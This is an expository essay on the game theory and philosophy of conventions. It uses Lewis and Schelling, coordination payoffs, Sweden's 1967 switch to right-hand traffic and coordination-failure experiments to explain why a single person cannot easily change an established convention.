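# Why established conventions resist unilateral deviation

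## Coordination games and the lone deviator

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that persists because others follow it or have followed it, although several other patterns would have worked. Driving on the right is the standard example, and others include greeting people with "hello", accepting banknotes for goods and using words in their usual senses. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) describes conventions as "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Philosophers disagree over the definition, which David Lewis based on mutual expectation and Ruth Millikan on copying. On both accounts, a country that drives on the right could just as well have driven on the left.

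Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when all its drivers switched sides together. A single driver who had switched a year earlier would have met oncoming traffic and left the convention unchanged. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) states that people could make nearly any behaviour appropriate or inappropriate if they all changed at once, but that "individuals are powerless to unilaterally change established conventions and norms".

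Habit explains only a little of why conventions resist unilateral deviation. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on conventions that people keep with themselves, describes a woman called Tori who always feeds her cats just before bed, so that she need not remember whether she has already fed them. Tori could switch to mornings tomorrow. Driving on the right is just as arbitrary, but she cannot safely switch sides on her own, because the safe side of the road depends on where the other drivers are.

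### A driving game for two

Game theorists study this kind of dependence through coordination games, in which each agent does best by choosing an action that fits the others' actions, and more than one combination of actions fits together. An agent is anything that makes a choice, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the simplest version, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each picks a side. In each cell below, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

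| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B keeps right, A's best response is to keep right. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every agent is playing a best response to the rest. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis describes equilibrium as an absence of regret: "No one regrets his choice after he learns how the others chose." The table has two equilibria, both-left and both-right. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* adds a third, in which each driver picks a side at random with even odds, but this is worse for both drivers because they choose different sides half the time.

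A unilateral deviation occurs when one agent, the lone deviator, departs from a convention that all the others keep. If both drivers keep right, a driver who switches sides alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. An equilibrium like this, in which any lone deviator ends up worse off, is called strict. The definition rules out only improvement by one agent acting alone, and two drivers who switched sides together would lose nothing.

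People can coordinate by taking different actions. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. The two parties could not reconnect if both rang back, because they got a busy signal, or if both waited. Residents settled on a convention that the original caller rings back and the other waits, though the reverse would have worked almost as well.

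### The share at which switching pays

The driving game is a mild case because the two sides of the road are equally good. A lone deviator can also fail when the new practice is better than the old one. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, gives the example of a society where people seal contracts with a handshake, although a written agreement with a witness would serve them better. If one party insists on a written contract and the other thinks a handshake is enough, there is no deal. The inventor of the written contract cannot institute it alone because the other party must also agree to sign.

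Suppose that in each round every agent meets one random partner and must act before learning which practice the partner uses. Each of the two earns 1 if both use the old practice, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if their practices differ. If a share *p* of the other agents use the new practice, an agent who uses it too earns 2*p* on average, and an agent who stays with the old practice earns 1 − *p*. Switching therefore earns more when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. When a tenth of the others use the new practice, switching earns 0.2 on average and staying earns 0.9. When half of them use it, switching earns 1 and staying earns 0.5.

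The same steps work for any payoffs. Let *a* be the payoff from a match on the new practice and *b* from a match on the old, let *c* be the payoff to an agent who uses the new practice against a partner on the old, and *d* the payoff to an agent who uses the old against a partner on the new. The game is a coordination game when *a* > *d* and *b* > *c*. The new practice earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average and the old one *pd* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so switching pays when

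*p* > (*b* − *c*) / [(*a* − *d*) + (*b* − *c*)].

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Its numerator is what an agent loses by deviating alone while everyone else follows the old practice. A lone deviator faces *p* = 0 and therefore gets *c* instead of *b*, whatever the value of *a*. The first user of a new practice thus gets none of the benefit it would bring if the whole population adopted it, which largely explains why established conventions resist unilateral deviation.

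A larger benefit from an innovation lowers the share of others who must adopt it before switching is worthwhile. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) sets the payoff from matching on the innovation at 1 + α, with 1 for matching on the status quo and 0 for a mismatch. The break-even share is then 1/(2 + α), which is one half when the innovation brings no gain and one third when its payoff is double that of the status quo. The share falls to one tenth when the innovation's payoff is nine times that of the status quo, and it stays above zero for any finite gain.

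Payoffs from mismatches matter as much as payoffs from success. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it payoffs of 2 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for chasing a stag alone. The prize is again double the status quo, but the break-even share is now one half, because the hare hunter eats even when his partner goes after a stag. Lewis has a harsher example, in which one equilibrium pays both players 3 and the other pays them 1, but trying for the better one and missing costs 26. The formula gives 0.9. Lewis reads the number as a degree of confidence in a single partner's choice, where the population version reads it as a share of heads, and the arithmetic is identical. (The economist Thomas Schelling's critical number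 is a close relative.)

The break-even share describes one agent's payoffs, whereas a tipping threshold is the share of a population that must adopt an alternative before the rest follow. The two are equal if everyone mixes at random, knows the current share and plays a best response to it, but otherwise they can differ.

Random mixing is a strong assumption, since people deal mostly with the same few contacts. In *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Reich (2026) instead has agents respond to the share of adopters among their own contacts, and lets some groups decide jointly. In this model, adoption never begins if agents only decide individually and nobody plants a first adopter. Reich then takes eight agents in two tight clusters of four, each agent with three contacts inside its cluster and one outside, and lets the first cluster decide jointly. At a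 threshold of 3/10, those four adopt immediately, because each then has three quarters of its contacts on the new technology. The other four never adopt, because only one in four of their contacts has adopted. When Reich loosens the clusters by moving some weight onto the links between them, two agents in the second cluster reach 3/8 and adopt individually, and the last two follow. At a threshold of 7/10, however, the first cluster adopts in the tight network but not in the loosened one, where its members no longer have enough of their contacts among themselves. A convention can therefore change without everyone moving together. A small group that decides jointly may be enough to start the change, and how far it spreads depends on who deals with whom.

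### Three questions about a deviation

A lone deviation raises three questions: whether the deviator loses, whether the deviation disrupts the others, and whether it changes what they do next. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

When 99 of the 100 agents in the random-pairing game follow the old practice and one deviates, the deviator loses 1 in every round. Its partner in each round also loses 1, so each of the other 99 loses about 0.01 per round on average. An agent who never meets the deviator might not learn that there is one.

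A lone deviator does not always harm the others. If everyone hunts hare and one hunter goes after a stag, he goes hungry and the rest eat as before. Lewis also imagines a circle of "nasty people" who want to dress like the majority and want a badly dressed minority to sneer at. There the deviator suffers and the others enjoy it. To exclude cases like this, Lewis requires a convention to be not just an equilibrium but a coordination equilibrium, in which nobody would have been better off had any one agent acted otherwise, "either himself or someone else". The sneering circle fails this test, but hare hunting passes, and Lewis counts it as a convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller objects that a hare hunter has no preference that others hunt hare too.

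Whether a deviation changes later behaviour depends on how the others respond to it, which a payoff table does not show. If one agent adopts the better practice and keeps to it, the others may play best responses to what they saw in the previous round. In a group of three, each of the other two then sees half of its possible partners using the new practice. This is more than the one-third share needed to make switching worthwhile, so both switch after the deviator's first-round loss. In a group of four, the share is exactly one third and the others are indifferent. In groups of five or more, it is too small and the old practice stands.

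*A theory of appropriateness* infers somewhat hastily that individuals are powerless because conventions are self-enforcing, meaning that incentives pull behaviour back after a deviation. A lone deviator from a strict equilibrium loses almost by definition. The further claim that the others carry on as before depends on group size, memory and the way agents learn, and experiments can prove it wrong. A footnote in the paper already allows one exception, for individuals who persuade enough other people.

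### Conventions and norms

A convention need not be a norm, which is a behaviour upheld by approval and disapproval. A driver who keeps right to avoid a collision would do so even if nobody disapproved of driving on the left.

Many conventions are also enforced by punishment. Driving is one, since the police punish people who use the wrong side. Lewis argues that this makes no important difference. If he expected the other drivers on the left, he would be there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". Whether that argument holds depends on the size of the fine. Suppose the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, as before, and every user of the new practice is charged a fine *f*. Switching then pays only when *p*, the share of others who have switched, is above (1 + *f*)/3. A fine of 1 raises this break-even share from one third to two thirds. With a fine of 2 or more, switching doesn't pay even when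 everybody else has switched, so the old practice no longer depends on what others do and the game is no longer a coordination game. Lewis is in effect claiming that traffic fines are small compared with the harm of a head-on collision, which seems right.

Disapproval differs from a fine because fewer people impose it as more of them switch. If only partners who still follow the old practice impose the penalty, the share of people who must switch before switching becomes worthwhile is (1 + *f*)/(3 + *f*), where *f* is the penalty. A penalty of 1 gives one half and a penalty of 2 gives three fifths. The share stays below 1 however severe the penalty, so switching always becomes worthwhile once enough others have switched, though the share required may be very high.

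Some norms exist even though matching other people has no payoff in itself. *A theory of appropriateness* cites the bloody Russian conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Worshippers who did it differently would not have gotten in each other's way, but religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than conform.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks the separation goes too far. In her view, a convention concerns what people should do, and Lewis's account leaves this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see someone flout a convention see that person acting against everyone's preferences, including their own, and tend to reproach it. Gilbert answers that a tendency is not an essential connection. Perhaps ordinary usage supports her view, but the separation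 still helps explain persistence, because an experimenter can pay agents for matching and give them no means of punishing each other. If a convention survives a deviation under those conditions, disapproval cannot be the reason.

### Two senses of coordination failure

"Coordination failure" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a mismatch, as when two drivers meet in the same lane or two callers both ring back. It can also mean that a group stays at an outcome that all its members like less than another they could reach together. Reich uses the second meaning and cites research on latrines. A household gains more from building a latrine when its neighbours build too, so open defecation can persist in a village where the households' choices match but everyone would be better off if they all built at once.

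A lone deviator who wants to move a group from a worse convention to a better one has to begin by failing to coordinate with the others. A villager who builds a latrine before the neighbors do pays for it but gets only part of the benefit, and a hunter who goes after stag while the others hunt hare catches nothing.

### Histories and completions

Some of the agents in recent experiments are language models, which can act without comparing payoffs. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. It produces a continuation, or completion, by repeatedly drawing a symbol and adding it to the text. Some completions are far more probable than others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* gives the example of Alice, who is hungry,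 likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. Asked what Alice does next, a model will probably answer that she eats the apple. If the text also says that her friend Bob asks her to save the apple for him, the same model will probably answer that she eats the banana.

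## 1960–1973: Conventions as mutual expectations

A driver can work out from the payoffs of the driving game that he should keep to the side the others use, but not which side that will be. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) where people get their expectations about what others will do when they cannot talk to each other. In 1969, David Lewis built an account of convention on Schelling's answer.

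### Focal points

Schelling starts with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no plan for where to meet. She will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go. This chain of guesses never settles on a place. He may still find her if some place is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls an option like this a focal point, and later writers call its quality of standing out salience.

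He tried the idea on what he admits was an unscientific sample, many of them students. In the best-known puzzle, you have to meet somebody in New York City, with no arrangement about the place and no way of getting in touch. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Asked to guess the time as well, nearly everyone chose noon. Other puzzles offered a prize for giving the same answer as a partner or the rest of the group:

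| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Top left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

Two people drawn from the group that ticked squares would both have picked the top left corner about a third of the time. If they had ticked at random, they would have matched one time in sixteen.

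An option has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Focal points also depend on who is choosing. The most famous one in the literature, the information desk at Grand Central, was probably already a convention among the people who chose it. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that many of his respondents were at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England went to single-sex colleges. Couples met in New York, where their trains came into Grand Central, and looked for each other at the information desk. When he tried the question on students in later years, they almost never gave that answer.

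People also go along with focal points they don't like. In another of Schelling's games, players A and B each name heads or tails. Two heads pay A $3 and B $2, two tails pay A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch pays nothing. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although two tails would have paid B more. Schelling described each player as "the prisoner or the beneficiary of their mutual expectations". Against that group of A's, a B could expect to win about $1.45 by choosing heads and about $0.82 by choosing tails.

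One person can sometimes get around this in a group of two. Schelling imagines two parachutists who need to find each other, one of whom has a radio that can send but not receive. He announces where he is and says that he will wait there. The other has to do all the walking because he cannot propose a different meeting place.

### Lewis's definition

Most coordination problems are familiar to the people who face them. If two people happened to meet at a café yesterday and want to meet again today, they will probably both go back there. Lewis treats precedent as another source of salience, since the café stands out because they met there. A fictional precedent can work too. If I told you a story yesterday about friends who got separated on the subway and found each other at Charles Street, and you and I get separated on the subway today, we may both go to Charles Street.

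When people follow the same precedents again and again, the result is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Lewis's full definition, which concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. R is a convention if the following conditions hold whenever the situation arises, and the members have common knowledge that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
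2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If everybody conforms, or everybody but one, then all of them want that last one to conform too.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have had the same kind of support if people had been following it instead.

If a convention required everyone to conform, a single driver on the wrong side of the road would abolish the convention of driving on the right. Lewis settled on a requirement that allows occasional exceptions, but some critics think even this is too strict. Gilbert gives the example of a social circle in which sending a thank-you note after a dinner party is still the convention, although few people do it any more.

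The condition about preferences excludes situations where people's interests mostly conflict. The fourth condition includes Lewis's requirement of a coordination equilibrium, in which everyone, including a lone deviator, would prefer that the deviator conform.

Lewis requires a convention to have an alternative because conventions are arbitrary. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone compare the waggle dance, which honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. The bees coordinate well, and a different dance might have worked as well, but an individual bee probably has little choice about how to dance. This kind of coordination needs no expectations and is not a convention in Lewis's sense. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects to the further requirement that participants know about the alternative. He imagines an isolated people who believe, as their religion teaches, that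 theirs is the only possible language, and he thinks they still speak it by convention.

A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea, although a technical report by Friedell had treated it mathematically in 1967. Suppose that every driver keeps right, but each privately thinks the others do so out of habit and pay no attention to him. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, but no driver thinks the others expect anything of him. Lewis's definition of convention excludes this case because the drivers lack common knowledge of each other's expectations.

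This condition has drawn much criticism, including from Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, and Ruth Millikan later rejected most of the definition. Lewis himself thought that we rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, where a second-order expectation is one person's expectation about what another expects. Each expectation that people do have gives them a separate reason for the same action, so doubting one of them need not change what they do.

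### How precedent renews itself

Suppose a woman has driven all over the United States and seen thousands of cars on the right and almost none on the left. According to Lewis, she infers that nearly everyone in the country drives on the right, and that the man now coming towards her has had much the same experience, even if they have never seen any of the same cars. So she expects him to keep right, and she expects him to expect it of her. Because she wants to be on the same side as he is, this gives her a reason to keep right. They pass safely, and each has one more instance on which to base future expectations. Lewis calls the result a "metastable self-perpetuating system of preferences, expectations, and actions".

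The loop of mutual expectations doesn't depend on how the pattern began. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood and finally agree that each will take a different direction. At first they may keep to this because they promised, but over the years they forget the promise. A new man, Thomas, replaces one of them. He has never heard of any agreement, but he still goes in his predecessor's direction because he knows he will have that ground to himself.

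A person who deviates alone from a convention fails because the others act on expectations they have already formed from past cases.

A driver who deviates alone also does little to set a precedent. Lewis describes precedent as acquaintance with past *solved* instances of a problem. A near miss solves nothing, so it gives nobody a successful example of driving on the left. It may create a little doubt, but a driver who has met 9,999 cars keeping right and one keeping left still has overwhelming evidence that the next car will keep right. If she judges only by the share of cars she has seen on each side, about half would have to be on the left before it made sense for her to switch.

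The deviator's one remaining option is to change the others' expectations before he acts. Lewis points out that people can do this by telling each other what they intend, without promising anything. If one person publicly makes a promise that he will keep whatever happens, the others know they have to go along with him. This works well between two people, as it did for the parachutist. But in a large population where people meet at random, a listener who fully believes the announcement has learned about only one of the many people she might meet next.

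### Is precedent a reason?

Lewis's loop depends on people expecting the past to continue. Margaret Gilbert denies that rationality alone can justify this expectation. The two people who met at the café yesterday each have a reason to go back if the other will, but each also has a reason to go to the library if the other will. Yesterday's meeting matters only if she believes that he will act on it. If he is perfectly rational, he will act on it only if he believes that she will, and so on. However far they take this reasoning, they find only reasons that depend on what the other does, and these support going to the library as much as going to the café.

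Gilbert (1989) first made the argument about salience in general. She accepts, and is glad, that people are guided by what stands out, but she denies that they do it because they are rational: "We act blindly." She extended the argument to precedent in *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (Gilbert, 1990). She argues that a successful precedent doesn't help rational agents, and that they may need the kind of commitments that agreements create. She therefore understands a social convention as a principle that a group accepts together.

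Lewis claimed slightly less than this suggests. He writes that we may tend to repeat what worked when we have no strong reason to do otherwise. Even if nobody has this tendency, people may expect it of each other, and that expectation is enough to bring them back to the café. But a tendency is a fact about human psychology, which is roughly Gilbert's point.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, defend Lewis by reconstructing his theory more formally. They argue that game theorists had misread him by relying on later definitions of common knowledge. Those definitions concern what agents know, whereas Lewis analyses the ways of reasoning open to them, including induction. On this reading, the woman on the American road can predict the other driver's choice by generalising from the many drivers she has watched, much as she would about the weather, without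 having to deduce it from his rationality. Her expectation comes from outside Gilbert's circle of conditional reasons, and once she has it, she has an ordinary reason to keep right.

Induction has its own difficulty because any run of past cases fits more than one pattern. In Lewis's example, I phoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you phoned me and the line has gone dead again. The precedent could be that the original caller calls back, in which case you should call, or that I call back, in which case I should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sugden takes this kind of problem further. An opponent who has always made one choice might be following the rule "always do this" or the rule "do this until a certain date and then do the opposite". Two people can learn to coordinate only if they extrapolate from the past in the same way, so Sugden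 concludes that they need a shared sense of which patterns are natural. That shared sense is a form of salience that applies to patterns instead of individual choices.

*Coordination and Hyperrationality* answers Gilbert differently. It accepts that agents who are rational in the game theorist's sense may fail to coordinate, but argues that where rationality permits more than one choice, fully rational agents can use that freedom to coordinate without first accepting a principle together.

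The inductive reply seems convincing for driving, where everyone has seen thousands of cases, and weaker for two people who have met at a café once. Driving is closer to what Lewis wanted to explain. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* credits him with beginning the analysis of games that recur within a population. The dispute is about whether people are justified in following precedent, and a lone deviator loses either way. The dispute matters more for how a convention might end. If Lewis is right, good evidence that the others are about to change should be enough to make people change too. On Gilbert's view, they may also have to give up a principle they accepted as a group.

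### Helmets and the critical number

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, and *Newsweek* looked at why professional players still went without helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with this story. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, all the players would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston could see that he had not.

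The paper is about choices between two options where one person's choice affects other people's payoffs, an effect economists call an externality. Schelling assumes that each option's payoff is the same for everyone and depends only on how many people choose each option. He plots both payoffs against the number of people choosing the second option and looks at where the two curves cross.

Whether the players needed a permanent helmet rule or only a temporary one depends on why they went without helmets. *Newsweek* reported vanity and fear of ridicule, but also a belief that helmets made a player less effective. If that belief is decisive, each player would rather go without a helmet however many others wear one, and the league would always have to enforce its rule. If the main obstacle is ridicule, which like other disapproval fades as more people switch, the league could drop the rule once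 everyone was used to helmets. Schelling thinks the distinction between improvements that last on their own once people have reached them and those that need enforcement matters more than the exact shape of the curves.

Conventions are among the improvements that sustain themselves. Suppose that in each round, each of 24 agents is equally likely to be paired with any of the other 23. As before, paired agents earn 1 each if both use the old practice, 2 each if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. When *m* agents have switched, a switcher can meet *m* − 1 other switchers and so earns 2(*m* − 1)/23 on average. An agent who still uses the old practice can meet 23 − *m* others who use it and so earns (23 − *m*)/23 on average.

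| Agents using the new practice | Average payoff to each of them | Average payoff to each of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 13 | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 2.00 | – |

Joining the switchers raises their number by one, so an agent should compare his current payoff with what a switcher earns at that higher number. With seven switchers, an outsider earns 0.70 and would get 0.61 by becoming the eighth, so he stays. With eight, he earns 0.65 and would get 0.70 as the ninth. From then on, outsiders gain by switching, and they gain more with each agent who joins. The threshold of eight switchers is the break-even share of one third, rounded up to whole agents.

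With eight switchers, though, each one earns 0.61 and would get 0.70 by going back, because that would leave only seven. Outsiders also have a reason to switch, so the outcome depends on who moves first. If an outsider joins, none of the nine switchers gains by going back, and people abandon the old practice. If a switcher drops out first, they abandon the new one instead.

Even when nine agents switch, each earns only 0.70, less than the 1 they earned before anyone switched. Switchers earn more than 1 only when there are at least 13 of them. The average payoff across all 24 agents is lowest with eight switchers, at about 0.64, and exceeds its starting level only with 17 or more. A group that wants to begin the change therefore needs either patience or a quick response from the others.

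Schelling's "critical number" is the number of people who must switch together to be better off than if nobody had switched, even if no one else follows. In this example it is 13. It differs from the number at which outsiders start to follow, which is 8 here, and either can be larger. Here the old practice gets worse as people leave it, so outsiders want to follow before the switchers have recovered their losses. Schelling also considers cases where a switch benefits everyone, including those who stay behind. Disarming might be one, since each person who gives up a weapon makes life safer for everyone else, armed or not. A group that disarms may then be better off than when everybody was armed, but still be too small to persuade anyone else to join. Each member would do even better by picking up his weapon again, so a group of this size needs some discipline to stay together.

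A half-finished change can be unpleasant in other ways. Schelling suggests that, with daylight saving time, living among people who are divided is harder than being out of step with everyone. A person on daylight time can adjust if all the others keep standard time, but if they are divided, he never knows which time the person he is dealing with keeps.

Real populations also contain people who switch more easily than others, and the change may stop partway. In one of Schelling's diagrams, once a fifth of the population has switched, more people find it worthwhile, and their switching leads others to follow. The process ends at two fifths, because everyone left would switch only if more people already had. The diagram is hypothetical, and experimenters measured such thresholds in groups of people only much later.

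Individuals can sometimes overturn a convention without coordinating, by way of a third option. Suppose that this option is better than the old practice even for someone who adopts it alone, and that its users make the new practice more attractive. People adopt it one by one until the new practice becomes better still, and then they all move on to that. Schelling calls the third option "always a bridesmaid, never a bride" and leaves the reader to think of examples. Equipment that works with both an old and a new standard might be one. This route works only because the intermediate step spares people a mismatch with those around them.

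Without such a step, people can get stuck, each waiting for the others to go first. When everyone is choosing for the first time, Schelling thinks talking may be enough, since nobody has a reason to deviate once they all expect the better outcome. Talk may not be enough when many people have to trust each other. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but who keeps whatever arrives if even one does not. Lewis is practically certain that the millionaire will never have to pay, and says he would keep his own $10. Schelling says that people need an organised switch to change an established convention, such as which side of the road they drive on.

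### Sweden, September 1967

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Its neighbours Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic. Even so, about 83 percent of voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and a state commission prepared the roads and ran a long publicity campaign.

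In the early hours of Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept all but essential traffic off the roads. At 4:50, any vehicle still out had to stop, cross carefully to the right-hand side and stop again. At 5:00 it could drive on. Road crews had put up new signs and signals and kept them covered until that night.

The campaign gave every driver the same date and hour, so anyone who had heard the announcement could assume that the other drivers had heard it too and were assuming the same about him. This comes close to common knowledge in Lewis's sense. The drivers also had to follow the odd kind of pattern that worries Sugden, keeping left until a certain moment and right from then on. Nobody could have learned it from experience on Swedish roads. How people had voted mattered little, because a driver who had wanted to keep left still had to avoid the cars he now expected on the right.

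On the Monday after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, 125 road accidents were reported, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and none was fatal. Motor insurance claims fell by about 40 percent but returned to normal within six weeks, and by 1969 accident rates were back to their old level. Drivers were probably more careful on the unfamiliar side, and temporary speed limits slowed them down. If many of them had kept driving on the left, even for a few days, head-on collisions would have raised the figures.

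## 1990–1993: Learning groups that get stuck

Swedish drivers knew when to change sides because the state had told all of them. Most groups get no such announcement, so their members have to judge what others will do from what they have seen them do. Lewis gave experience a large role in his account, but his agents also reason about each other's reasoning. Around 1990, economists began to ask how much experience could explain about conventions without that kind of reasoning.

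Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the change as a shift from a deductive view to an inductive one. In the deductive view, players predict what the others will do from a complete model of how they decide. In the inductive view, players are much less sophisticated and extrapolate from earlier rounds. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, treats an equilibrium as the steady state of a community whose members grope towards better choices without looking far ahead. Such agents don't need common knowledge, or even a view about what the others expect.

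### The minimum-effort experiment

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each of them choose a number from 1 to 7, without talking. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, calls the number a player's effort and gives the payoff rule. In dollars per round, each player earned

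0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

The group does only as well as its least energetic member, and any effort the others make above that level is wasted. In a later paper, Crawford compares this to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for the last person.

The game has seven equilibria, one for each number that everybody might choose. Here are the payoffs for three of the seven efforts:

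| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Suppose all 15 members of a group choose effort 1 and earn $0.70 each. If one player raises her effort to 7 alone, the minimum stays at 1 and her earnings fall by 60 cents to $0.10. Even going up to 2 costs her 10 cents. If all 15 went up to 7 together, each would gain 60 cents, or $9 per round for the group. But if one player stayed at 1, the other 14 would earn only $0.10 each, so Schelling's critical number here is the whole group.

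However, one player can lead the whole group to choose lower numbers. If everyone chooses 7 and one player drops to 1, his pay falls from $1.30 to $0.70, while the other 14 get only $0.10 each. Anyone who expects him to choose 1 again earns the most by choosing 1 too.

The groups played ten rounds and learned only the lowest effort chosen in each. Their choices varied widely at first but soon moved toward the lowest possible effort. In further treatments with some of the groups, the experimenters removed the cost of effort, restored it, and then split the groups into pairs.

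| Treatment | What the players did |
|---|---|
| Whole group, ten rounds | 72% reached the lowest effort |
| Whole group, effort free | 84% chose 7 at once and 96% by round 5 |
| Whole group, effort costly again | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | Choices drifted with no clear trend |
| Pairs with the same partner throughout | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

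The players evidently understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when it cost them nothing. Despite that recent precedent, they did not keep choosing 7 once effort had a cost. Lack of information doesn't seem to explain this either. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's choices instead of just the minimum, and Crawford reports that this seems to have made little difference.

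Group size probably made the difference. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks the others are too. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose it and $0.10 if any of them doesn't, while choosing 1 pays $0.70 for certain. She should choose 7 only if she thinks it more likely than not that all the others will. In a pair, she needs to be just over 50 percent confident in her partner, but in a group of 15, with the 14 others choosing independently, she needs to be about 95 percent confident in each of them, because 0.95 to the 14th power is just under one half.

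Players with a fixed partner could also try to lead. Someone who goes from 1 to 7 gives up 60 cents per round and earns it back in the first round after the partner follows. Crawford thinks this was the only treatment in which players chose partly to influence later rounds. With a new partner each round, a player has no reason to lead. Going up one step costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if the partner chooses at least that number, so it pays only when more than half of the population does. The best reply is then the population's median effort, which could be any of the seven numbers.

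In a follow-up in 1991, the same experimenters paid players in groups of nine according to the group's median effort and how close their own effort was to it. Nearly every group settled on the median of its first round. In a group that settled at 4, each member earned $1.00 per round and would have gotten $0.55 by choosing 7 alone. Here a lone deviator could not lower or raise the median when everyone else agreed.

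Other experimenters repeated the collapse with groups as small as six. But Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, survey such experiments and conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when the best outcome paid more, and when they had more rounds with less money at stake in each. In a two-person stag hunt, letting both players send messages eliminated coordination failure, while letting only one do so did not. Their conclusion seems right as a warning against generalising from one payoff table. However, most of the remedies make it cheaper to move first or easier to move together, which suggests that the original groups failed because moving first was too expensive and moving together was too hard.

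### Learning from a small sample

Ten rounds are too few to show what happens to a convention over generations, as new people replace the old ones. Young took up this question in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), with a model in which different agents, drawn at random from a large population, play the same game in each period. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, sets out the model, which Young calls adaptive play. In each period:

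1. Each agent looks at *k* plays chosen at random from the last *m*.
2. The agent assumes that the other side will behave as it did in that sample, and usually chooses the best reply.
3. Occasionally the agent makes a mistake and chooses something else.
4. The new play goes into the record and the oldest one drops out.

In this model, a convention is a strict equilibrium that the agents have played *m* times in a row. Every sample then looks the same and has the same best reply, so agents deviate from the convention only by mistake.

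In a wide class of games, agents who start from a muddled record will eventually reach a convention even without mistakes, provided that each sees only a small enough part of the record. If they all see the whole record, they may never reach one. Two people who meet in a corridor and remember the same encounters may step aside together, then step back together, and so on forever. If they remember different encounters, one may move while the other stays put.

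Young's example of handshakes and written contracts applies here too. A match on handshakes has a payoff of 1 and a match on written contracts has a payoff of 2, so a written contract is again the better choice if more than a third of the other side uses one. Suppose each buyer and seller hears what the other side did in four of the last eight deals.

Everyone seals deals with a handshake until one buyer mistakenly insists on a written contract. A seller whose sample of four past deals includes this one sees one written contract and three handshakes. Based on that sample, a written contract would earn her 0.50 on average and a handshake 0.75, so she offers a handshake. After eight more deals, the record no longer includes the mistake.

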